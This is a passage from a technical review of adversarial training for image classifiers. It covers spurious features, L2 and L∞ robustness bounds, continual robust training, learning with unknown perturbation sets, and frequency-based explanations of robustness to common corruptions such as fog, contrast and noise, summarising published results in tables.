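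The procedure is only approximate for L2 attacks, because their direction also depends on the sizes of the weights. In the bottom row, it gives the spurious feature 1.27 times the weight of the core feature, compared with 1.22 times under full L2 training and 0.89 times without an attack. The two papers agree that, with unit variances, full L2 training always increases the relative weight of the spurious feature in this model, provided that the best classifier without an attack is unique.

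In simulations with two inputs, Wang and colleagues found that perturbing the data at every training step gave the same overall pattern as their formulas. They did not test real images, because separability is hard to measure in them. They regard a full theory of standard adversarial training as an open problem.

### Scale, separability and the starting point

The two models differ in several assumptions that affect their predictions for L∞ training.

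| | Moayeri and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious weight before any attack | Zero | Positive when ζ is above ½ |
| Feature scale | Equal, or larger for spurious features | Unit variance, means from 0.5 to 3 |
| Separability | Not defined, since the task is regression | m from 0.25 to 9 for each feature |
| Correlation | Varied, through the covariance of the inputs | Varied, through ζ |
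| Budget | Varied from small to large | 0.01 for L∞, √d times that for L2 |
| Broken correlation, after L2 training | Higher error | Lower accuracy |
| Broken correlation, after L∞ training | Higher error if spurious features have the larger scale | Higher accuracy if the bias is moderate or the core feature is easier, lower if the bias is strong and the spurious feature is easier |

The conditions on scale and separability are related. With unit variances, a feature with a larger m also has a larger mean, so cancelling it takes a larger L∞ change. Wang and colleagues' calculations therefore vary separability and scale together.

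Changing the core feature's scale without changing its separability can reverse the result. Dividing the core input in the middle row of the previous table by ten gives it a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its separability is still 4, and ordinary training still gives 96.4% accuracy on balanced data. But an L∞ attack of 0.1 now removes half of the core feature's mean and only a tenth of the spurious feature's. As expected from the scale argument of Moayeri and colleagues, L∞ training now lowers balanced accuracy to 92.5%, whereas at the original scale it raised it to 96.5%.

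The remaining difference is how much the model relies on the spurious feature after ordinary training. L∞ training can reduce this reliance only if there is some to begin with, as there is in many image classifiers. This could explain why the wider ResNet-50 networks relied less on backgrounds after L∞ training. Testing this explanation would require estimating the scale and separability of backgrounds and objects in those images.

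## Bounds on robustness to perturbation types absent from training

Adversarial training can leave a classifier less robust to perturbations under another norm or more reliant on image backgrounds, so accuracy under the training attack is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks. Any guarantee for a perturbation set T that was absent from training requires a known relation between T and the perturbation set S used in training.

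### What a guarantee in one norm covers in another

If S contains every change in T, robust risk on T can't exceed robust risk on S. For a linear classifier, the same bound holds whenever T lies in the convex hull of S. If the hull must be scaled up by a factor of c to contain T, changes in T can remove up to c times as much margin as changes in S.

For nonlinear classifiers, a guarantee in one norm covers only the largest ball of the other norm that fits inside S. A guarantee for all Lp changes up to ε covers all Lq changes up to

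- ε, if q is at most p;
- ε · d^(1/q − 1/p), if q is larger than p.

The table applies this to the usual CIFAR-10 limits, with d = 3,072.

| Withstands all changes up to | L1 covered | L2 covered | L∞ covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

No guarantee for one norm covers perturbations up to the usual limit in another. The L∞ ball contains points at an L2 distance of ε√d, or 1.74, from its centre, but its L2 guarantee ends at 0.031, because an L2 attacker can leave the ball by changing a single colour value by slightly more than 8/255. Random changes are rarely so concentrated, and a change of L2 length 0.4 in a random direction stays inside the L∞ ball about 96% of the time.

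### Variation of the features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study targets T that contain S and more. They split a network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that acts on the features. If N(x) is the set of all perturbed versions of x, the variation of h across N is

V(h, N) = mean of max { ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ : x₁, x₂ in N(x) }.

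Suppose g magnifies differences between features by at most a factor σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in g's output. Then

average worst loss on T − average worst loss on S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T).

The result follows because the worst input in S(x) and the worst input in T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition.

For a linear score w·x and a norm ball of size ε, the variation is 2ε‖w‖\*, twice the margin that an attack can remove.

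The learner can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 and

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every extractor in the class. If such a function exists, lowering the variation on S also lowers the bound for T. After ordinary training there is generally no such function, because S contains only the unperturbed input and the source variation is always zero.

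"Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks" uses a function s to bound how far the target perturbations T can move a model's features, given how far the training perturbations S can move them. For linear feature extractors and norm balls, the paper proves that s can be linear if the weight matrix doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. Comparing the norms directly gives a linear bound without that condition, because if T fits inside S enlarged c times, T can move a linear extractor's features at most c times as far as S can. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, c is about 16 when S is the L∞ ball and T adds the L2 ball, and about 3.5 when the balls are swapped.

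An expansion function can exist and still be useless. Two classifiers on the strong-and-weak-feature data, with 10,000 weak features and α = 4, illustrate this. One uses x₀, the other averages the weak features, and both are scaled to a typical margin of 1.

| Classifier | Variation, L∞ changes up to 0.08 | Variation, L1 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ only | 0.16 | 4 |
| Average of weak features | 4 | 0.01 |

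A learner trained only on L∞ attacks to reduce variation will choose x₀, which the L1 attack can reverse. The expansion function has a slope of 25 here, so the bound on the L1 variation is 25 × 0.16 = 4. The bound is correct, but half of it is twice the margin, so it does not rule out the reversal.

The theorem also limits the difference in loss, not in error rate. Halving a linear classifier's weights, for example, halves its variation without changing its predictions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can change by up to √2 times the change in the logits, the class scores that a network turns into probabilities. A variation of 2 in the logits therefore allows the loss to rise by 2.8, while assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

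### Training for low variation

The bound suggests adding the source variation to adversarial training, which then minimises

mean of [ max loss over S(x) + λ · max { ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ : x₁, x₂ in S(x) } ].

For a linear score, the new term is an ordinary added penalty, 2λε‖w‖\*.

Dai and colleagues applied the penalty to the logits of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives union accuracy against the training attack, L∞ changes up to 12/255, L2 changes up to 1, small spatial distortions (StAdv), and colour shifts (ReColor).

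| Training | No attack | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞, λ = 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The gains are large but start from almost nothing, and the L∞ network lost ten points of clean accuracy. Its accuracy under the larger L2 attack didn't improve (24.9% before and 24.4% after).

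The penalty also helped perceptual adversarial training, which limits attacks by a learned measure of visual similarity. With a training limit of 0.5, it raised union accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. Doubling the limit without the penalty gave 27.8%, but clean accuracy was 71.6% instead of 85.1%. At the larger limit, the penalty added only one point to union accuracy.

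To look for an expansion function, Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved ResNet-18 models for each training norm and drew the lowest line through zero that lay above all the points. The slope was 1.00 from L∞ to the union of L∞ and L2. It was 16.1 from L2 to the same union, far above the maximum of 3.5 for a linear extractor. These networks therefore don't behave like linear maps over the whole perturbation set, although an incomplete search for the source variation could also inflate the slope. Dai and colleagues leave open whether such a line exists for all networks, which a fit to 315 of them can't prove.

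### Updating a model when a new attack appears

A defender who can't anticipate an attack may still be able to respond quickly. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a model against one attack and fine-tune it whenever researchers discover another. They aim for a low loss against every known attack, but allow a higher loss for a short period after each discovery.

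Their theorem compares two attacks without assuming that one set contains the other. Let Dᵢ(x) be the largest distance that attack i can move the logits of x away from their unperturbed values. With probability at least 1 − ρ over n random examples, the gap between the two average losses is at most

M₁ · mean( D₁(x) + D₂(x) ) + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n ),

where M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits and M₂ is its maximum. The first term comes from going from one perturbed input to the other by way of the unperturbed one. The second allows for the finite sample and is about 0.014 · M₂ for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. The conditions leave out the two most common losses, since cross-entropy has no fixed maximum and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary. A margin loss cut off at both ends would satisfy them.

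The bound contains the logit distance for the new attack, which the defender can't measure in advance. The method penalises this distance for the known attacks and relies on the benefit carrying over to the new one. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to L2 training raised union accuracy over L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%, before any training on the last three. In a test on twelve attacks with half the penalty, union accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

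The researchers then introduced StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks in turn. The table gives results after the last update. Total times are the sums of the times reported for each stage. "Sampled attacks" means each batch used one known attack, and attacks on which the model had a high loss were drawn more often.

| Fine-tuning | No attack | Union of four | Last update, hours | Total, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
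| New attack only | 90.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 90.5 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| Sampled attacks | 86.6 | 29.4 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Sampled attacks, with penalty | 87.6 | 34.9 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack | 83.6 | 36.0 | 8.5 | 26.8 |

The penalty reduced forgetting, but repeated training on old attacks mattered more. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack without the penalty gave slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time, though the penalised model was faster to update and had higher clean accuracy. Training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks reached 37.4% in 61 hours.

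During initial training, random noise can replace the attack in the penalty. It improved robustness to unseen attacks about as much as the attack did, with less computation. During fine-tuning, however, random noise often lowered union accuracy.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, choose the attack for each training step with a method from multi-armed bandits, the problem of dividing trials among options with unknown payoffs. An attack v earns a reward R if the loss on it has been falling and if training on it seems to lower the losses on other attacks. Its probability of selection is proportional to an importance weight times

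exp(αR) + √( 2 ln N / Nᵥ ),

where Nᵥ counts the steps that used v and N counts all steps. The second term favours attacks that the method has rarely tried.

The paper fine-tunes on all 21 of its attacks, so the results don't measure robustness to attacks absent from training. It calls the attacks unforeseen only in the sense that the initial training left most of them out. Weighted average robustness on CIFAR-10 was 51.8%, versus 51.5% for E-AT, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over five runs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gain over the best alternative was 1.4 points.

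A preliminary experiment in the same paper bears more directly on transfer. The researchers fine-tuned an L∞-trained network on each of 11 attacks separately and measured its accuracy against all 11. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points, even though the average includes the attack used for fine-tuning. Training on Lp attacks tended to improve robustness to the other kinds of attack, but training on most of those other kinds reduced robustness to Lp attacks.

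### Learning an unknown set through its attacks

Learning theorists have studied what a learner can achieve if it doesn't know the perturbation set but can observe attacks from it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) begins with a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that no allowed perturbation causes an error or returns one that does.

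One of their algorithms uses an online learner, which revises its classifier after every mistake. The algorithm goes through the training examples, queries the oracle about each, and gives every successful perturbation to the online learner with the correct label. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. If some classifier in the class withstands every allowed perturbation, it labels all the returned perturbations correctly, so the number of revisions can't exceed the Littlestone dimension L of the class. This is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force on the best online learner when some classifier in the class is always right. The algorithm therefore finishes within L + 1 passes. A number of training examples proportional to L/ε, plus a term for the confidence level, is enough for a robust risk of at most ε on new data.

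This works for any perturbation set, including a union, since the learner can query a separate oracle for each part. But the Littlestone dimension L can be much larger than the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers that split a line at one of n thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an L of about log₂ n, because each mistake may rule out only half of the remaining thresholds. With unlimited precision, L is infinite for both threshold and linear classifiers.

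Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite L is necessary if the perturbation set can be anything. Their proof uses thresholds to construct many possible perturbation sets for the same data. Even a learner that knows the data distribution exactly must still find the true set, which takes at least about ½ log₂ n queries for n thresholds. The number of examples a second algorithm needs doesn't depend on L, but it may need exponentially many queries.

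A learner with weaker access to the perturbation set gets weaker guarantees. If it has only an imperfect attack algorithm, such as PGD, it can guarantee low error against future attacks by that algorithm. A stronger attack on the same perturbation set may still succeed, as gradient-free attacks did against Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained MNIST network. If the learner instead faces a real attacker after deployment and learns the correct label after each attack, at most L attacks can succeed. With a million thresholds, L is about 20, and some attacker can succeed about 10 times against any learner.

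### Sets known to belong to a family

A learner may know that the attacker uses an L2 ball without knowing its radius. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study learners that know a family of perturbation sets containing the true one. They call a family totally ordered if, for any two of its sets, one makes each classifier in the class vulnerable at every point where the other does. For example, balls of different radii in the same norm form a totally ordered family. The table shows what is possible for classes with finite VC dimension. In the table, a "robust classifier" is one in the class with zero robust risk on the true set.

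| Family of possible sets | Training examples only | With a perfect attack oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Totally ordered, robust classifier exists | Always learnable | Always learnable |
| Totally ordered, no robust classifier | Can be impossible | Always learnable |
| A few ordered families, robust classifier exists | Can be impossible | Always learnable |
| Any family | Can be impossible | Can be impossible |

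In the first case, the learner finds the largest perturbation set in the family for which some classifier makes no errors on the training data under attack. The true set can't be larger in this ordering, so protection against the chosen set also covers the true set. The bound on the number of examples is proportional to v · 2^v, where v is the VC dimension. This product is already about 21 million at v = 20, so the bound gives no practical guarantee for large networks.

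A learner that doesn't know which perturbations to expect can fail when no classifier is robust to them, as a two-point example shows. Suppose the input is equally likely to be 0, with label 1, or 1, with label 0. An attacker can move it by up to 0.1 or up to 1, and the learner doesn't know which limit applies. A threshold halfway between the points is always right if the limit is 0.1 and always wrong if it is 1. In the second case, a constant answer would be right half the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can match the best classifier in both. A single oracle query about the threshold would reveal the limit.

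Balls of unknown radius in any of several norms form a union of ordered families, one for each norm. A learner with an oracle can train one candidate for each norm and use the oracle to choose among them. Lechner and colleagues show that without an oracle, even two ordered families can make the task impossible.

Their example for the last row uses inputs at −3 and 3 with different labels. An attacker can move the left point by less than a and the right point by less than b, with a + b = 6. Only a threshold at exactly a − 3 withstands both attacks, and no finite number of queries is enough to find it. The search is this hard because there is no gap between the ranges the two points can reach. If a + b were at most 5, the working thresholds would fill an interval at least 1 wide, and repeated halving would find one within three tries.

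Allowing the classifier to abstain removes this obstacle. In Lechner and colleagues' version of the loss, abstaining on an unperturbed input counts as an error, but abstaining on a perturbed one does not. The learner can train one classifier as if only the left point moved and another as if only the right point moved, and answer only where they agree. This needs no oracle, and it works for any finite union of ordered families if a robust classifier exists. However, the classifier in the example may abstain on every input between −3 and 3, including harmless ones missing from the training data.

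## What the models predict about corruptions never seen in training

Variation bounds limit how much worse an unfamiliar perturbation can be than a familiar one, but they don't predict whether training will help or hurt against it. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, a short calculation does predict this, with gains against some corruptions and losses against others. Experiments on image classifiers have found both.

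### Noise on one feature

Suppose examples of class y come from N(yμ, I), and a corruption adds independent Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C. The margin y(w·x) of a classifier with weights w then has mean w·μ and variance wᵀ(I + C)w, so its error rate is

Φ( −w·μ / √(wᵀ(I + C)w) ).

The weights that minimise this error are (I + C)⁻¹μ, which give less weight to noisier features.

In an example with two features and μ = (1, 1), ordinary training weights the features equally. Training with noise of variance 8 on feature 2 raises that feature's total variance from 1 to 9, so its best weight falls to 1/9. The figures are error rates in percent.

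| Weights | No noise | Noise on feature 2 | Noise on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| (1, 1/9) | 13.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |

Noise of variance v on one feature multiplies the variance of the margin by 1 + v·s, where s is that feature's share of the squared weights. Training with noise on feature 2 raises feature 1's share from 50% to 99%, so noise on feature 1 does more damage than before. The model predicts that training improves robustness to corruptions in the same directions as the training perturbation but reduces robustness to corruptions of the features the classifier now relies on.

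Noise that is equally strong in all directions has no such effect. If C is a multiple of I, the best weights are still proportional to μ, and training on noise changes nothing. Gaussian noise can shift a classifier from some features to others only if the features differ in how much they vary.

### From features to frequencies

Image features differ in this way. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and form edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform, which calculates the strength of each wave, amounts to a rotation of the input space, so noise that is equally strong in every pixel is also equally strong at every frequency. Natural images, however, vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones.

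The earlier example, with means y and 0.2y and variances 1 and 0.01, has the same structure if the first input represents a low-frequency component and the second a high-frequency one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both inputs raises the first's variance by only 9% but the second's tenfold. Training on this noise therefore cuts the second input's weight from 20 times the first's to 2.2 times, compared with 1.7 times after training against L2 attacks. The figures are again error rates in percent.

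| Training | No noise | Equal noise on both inputs | Noise of variance 3 on the low-frequency input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 21.8 | 3.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.0 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| L2 attacks | 9.2 | 12.7 | 25.1 |

Both kinds of robust training reduce errors under equal noise by about nine points and raise errors under low-frequency noise by about twenty.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for trained networks in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They argue that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise make a network rely more on low frequencies, so it does better on corruptions that mainly change high frequencies, such as noise and many kinds of blur, and worse on those that mainly change low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast. They argue from experiments and don't use the Gaussian formula.

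### The results that prompted the explanation

Ford and colleagues had already reported the pattern in 2019. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one trained against L∞ perturbations, and one trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10-C images classified correctly, averaged over the five severities except in the last two rows.

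| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

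Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy over all the corruptions from 76.3% to about 81%, despite large losses on fog and contrast. The results were less uniform for blur than for noise. Adversarial training improved accuracy on three of the five blurs, while noise training improved it only on glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so resembles noise.

The loss on contrast is also less certain than the loss on fog. Yin and colleagues tested networks with the same architecture, and their adversarially trained network has the same 77.0% average accuracy under contrast. But their ordinary network averages 82.3%, ten points lower than that of Ford and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy under contrast by either 15 points or 5, depending on which ordinary network is the baseline. The 5-point loss is smaller than the 9-point loss on unaltered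 images in the same comparison. For fog, both papers report a loss of between 17 and 18 points.

### Testing the frequency account

Yin and colleagues developed their account to explain these losses, so the losses can't confirm it. Their additional experiments are better evidence because they changed the frequencies directly.

One experiment added a single wave of L2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 test images and repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two networks trained adversarially or with noise were much more robust than it at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. A second experiment added random noise of length 8, restricted to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two in the narrowest low-frequency band, but the other two did far better with high-frequency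 noise.

They also filtered the inputs to networks during both training and testing. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, which for a linear classifier is equivalent to setting the high-frequency weights to zero. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under fog from 90.0% to 81.9% and raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3%. On ImageNet, a filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results support the link between frequencies and corruptions independently of the claim about what adversarial training does.

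One failed prediction was that, if training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions, training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but less robust to fog. Its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

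The linear model would also have predicted an improvement, because a linear classifier trained on fog noise gives less weight to low frequencies, which should protect it against any changes at those frequencies. Unlike this independent noise, real fog brightens the image and reduces its contrast, and its component waves line up to form smooth patches instead of combining at random. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore because natural images carry so much of their information there.

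They also trained networks on every available corruption except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% under contrast changes and from 67.7% to 93.4% under shot noise. It barely changed under fog, from 90.0% to 90.6%, even though the training images included contrast and brightness changes.

### Why contrast needs a further ingredient

Lowering the contrast scales an input x to cx, with c between 0 and 1. This changes the score w·x to c(w·x), which has the same sign, so a linear classifier without an offset gives the same answers at any contrast, whichever frequencies it relies on. The noise formula doesn't cover this case, because scaling reduces the variation within each class as much as the distance between the classes.

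Reduced contrast also differs from low-frequency noise because it shrinks an image's high-frequency components by the same factor as its low-frequency ones. It moves every pixel the same fraction of the way towards the image's average, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the image. Yin and colleagues' measure counts this as a low-frequency corruption because natural images are strongest at low frequencies.

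Changing the contrast of an input can change a linear classifier's answer if the classifier has an offset. When inputs are multiplied by c > 0, a classifier that answers with the sign of w·x + b behaves as if its offset were b/c. Suppose an input has mean 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 then has an error rate of 2.3%. Halving the input moves the means to 0.3 and 0.2, so the classifier puts almost every example in the second class. This example does not explain why adversarial training would make the problem worse.

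Noise added after the scaling also affects the error rate. If the corruption multiplies the input by c and then adds noise with covariance C, the error rate is the same as with noise of covariance C/c² at full contrast. Reducing contrast to a tenth therefore has the same effect as multiplying the variance of any later noise by 100. This effect should favour networks trained on noise, which is the opposite of the observed loss.

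Ford and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that this effect is real but too weak to explain the loss. They tested networks both on freshly corrupted images and on the published ImageNet-C files, which JPEG compression has altered slightly. At the mildest contrast level, noise training lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 66.5% on the fresh images but raised it from 62.5% to 63.9% on the compressed ones. At the second most severe level, it lowered accuracy on both, from 30.7% to 17.3% on the fresh images and from 16.2% to 13.1% on the compressed ones. A comparison on the published files alone would understate how much noise training hurts accuracy under low contrast.

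A network that ignores small differences would lose accuracy when contrast is reduced, which matches the direction of the observed effect. Suppose a feature is 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and training with perturbations has taught the network to treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as noise. At a quarter of the original contrast, the feature is 0.075 or −0.075, which the network ignores. An ordinary classifier that uses the feature's sign is unaffected. The L∞-trained MNIST network described earlier has thresholds of roughly this kind.

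This explanation predicts that training on stronger noise makes a network more sensitive to contrast, and Ford and colleagues' figures fit that prediction. Between the mildest contrast level and the next, accuracy fell by 0.5 points for the ordinary network and 2 for the adversarially trained one. It fell by 13 points after training on noise of up to 0.1 and by 26 after training on noise of up to 0.4. The figures were available before the explanation, though, and can't be used to tell whether the CIFAR-10 networks contain thresholds. Testing this would require measuring how the networks' internal units respond as contrast falls.

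Blur raises a similar problem, because it mostly weakens high frequencies instead of adding noise to them. In the two-input example, completely removing the high-frequency input gives every classifier in the table the same 15.9% error rate, since only the sign of the first input then matters. When the input is only partly removed, the ordinary classifier is still the most accurate. The linear model therefore predicts that a classifier loses less accuracy to blur after robust training, but it does not predict higher accuracy on blurred images. The gains that some networks show on blur must come from something the model leaves out.

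### Tests on later networks

Early papers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions on average. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that L∞ training can greatly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and contrast. They noted that this contradicted Ford and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10-C.

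The size of the training attack explains part of the disagreement. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different sizes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% after training against L∞ changes of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. L2 training reached its highest accuracy, 83.4%, at a limit of 0.1. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gain was less than one percentage point even at the best attack size.

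Kireev and colleagues found that reducing the attack size did not remove the tradeoff. Even at the smallest L2 limit they tried, accuracy under fog and contrast was lower than the ordinary network's. The best limit also varied between corruptions, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. These results are in the direction the frequency account predicts, and the networks were trained after Yin and colleagues had proposed that account.

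In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tissue scans, textiles, ground surfaces and other images in which fine texture carries most of the information. The networks still relied mainly on a few low-frequency components, which often came from shading or camera effects. Even mild fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur made little difference. Fog had much less effect on CIFAR-10, where the network used a wider range of frequencies.

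Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%. The test images were filtered after the fog was added, so the filter also removed part of the fog. For a linear classifier, this filtering is equivalent to giving the removed frequencies zero weight, as in the model. The result doesn't show that a network would learn to ignore fog in unfiltered images. Under blur, the same filtering sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to the higher frequencies carrying more information about the class but also being the ones that blur damages.

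Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results in *FastDINOv2* that fit less well. They trained an image model without labels, adding noise to a random square of each training image. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's features using clean images. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images from a 100-class version of ImageNet-C.

| Test images | Without noisy patches | With noisy patches |
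|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Contrast | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| Defocus blur | 33.8 | 32.7 |

The frequency account correctly predicts the large gain on noise, but it also predicts losses on fog and contrast, where performance improved slightly. The second prediction may have failed because a noisy patch leaves the rest of the image clean, so the network can resist noise without giving up high frequencies. The Gaussian model uses the same weights for every example, but a network can respond differently to noisy and clean regions.

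In the same paper, networks trained first on low-resolution images, which lack high frequencies, and then on full images became more accurate under fog and contrast corruptions and less accurate under noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude in the text that this schedule makes a network favour high frequencies, but in the caption of their results table they attribute a low-frequency bias to it. Someone reasoning only from the first-stage images might have predicted a low-frequency bias. Because the frequency label here describes the results after the fact, the results aren't evidence for the frequency account.

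*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) used a training penalty to make a network favour low frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% under fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% under contrast, while the average over all corruptions rose by 0.3 points. The changes are in the predicted direction but small, and accuracy on unaltered images also fell by 0.6 points.

Papers give the same corruption different frequency labels. Yin and colleagues treat Gaussian blur as a change to high frequencies because it removes them. Zhang and colleagues class it as mid-frequency, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it as the example of a low-frequency corruption. Testing a prediction about "low-frequency corruptions" therefore requires choosing a measure of frequency beforehand. Yin and colleagues used the share of a corruption's energy that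 passes a fixed high-pass filter, but they obtained the lines relating this share to the change in accuracy by fitting each network's results.

The weights on each frequency also need an independent measure. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the Fourier transform of the network's gradient with respect to its input. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w, so the result is exactly the weight on each frequency. They found that a network's sensitivities depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so adversarially trained networks may not all rely on the same frequencies.

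However, attacks on trained networks give some support to the assumption. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations against an adversarially trained network were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against an ordinary one. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that the low and middle frequencies of adversarial examples did the most damage to robust networks, while the middle and high frequencies did the most to ordinary ones.

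### Similarity to the training images

Distance from the original image predicts errors on corruptions poorly, although it determines what a norm-ball guarantee covers. Kireev and colleagues calculated that the most severe brightness change in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by 13.0 in L2 on average and the most severe fog by 10.2, although fog lowers accuracy much more. For elastic distortion, the L2 distance even falls as the severity rises.

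LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity that compares how a network's internal layers respond to two images, did better than L2 distance. It gives 0.13 for the brightness change and 0.33 for the fog, and it followed the rise in errors with severity more closely for every group of corruptions except noise. But these comparisons are about how much a corruption harms an ordinary network, and they don't predict which training will help against it.

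Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, address that question for data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. They describe a transformation t by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer h of an ordinarily trained network:

f(t) = mean of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the average of f(c), over samples c of the corruption, to the closest f(a) among sampled augmentations a. It uses the closest augmentation instead of an average over augmentations because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. Networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise unless it made up almost none of the mixture.

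They combined nine basic transformations in all 512 possible ways and trained a CIFAR-10 network on each combination. Smaller distances were associated with lower error rates. The rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.68 for fog and 0.66 for contrast, but only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

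Mintun and colleagues tested an implication of these correlations on a second benchmark. If augmentation helps mainly by resembling the test corruptions, its benefit should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the original benchmark. They built 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 furthest from the existing ones, at severities that gave a network with default augmentation about the same error rate as the existing ones did. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at the results for other augmentations. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in percent.

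| Augmentation | Original corruptions | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment, a learned mixture of transformations | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Patch Gaussian, noise in square patches | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix, combinations of common transformations | 11.1 | 16.0 |

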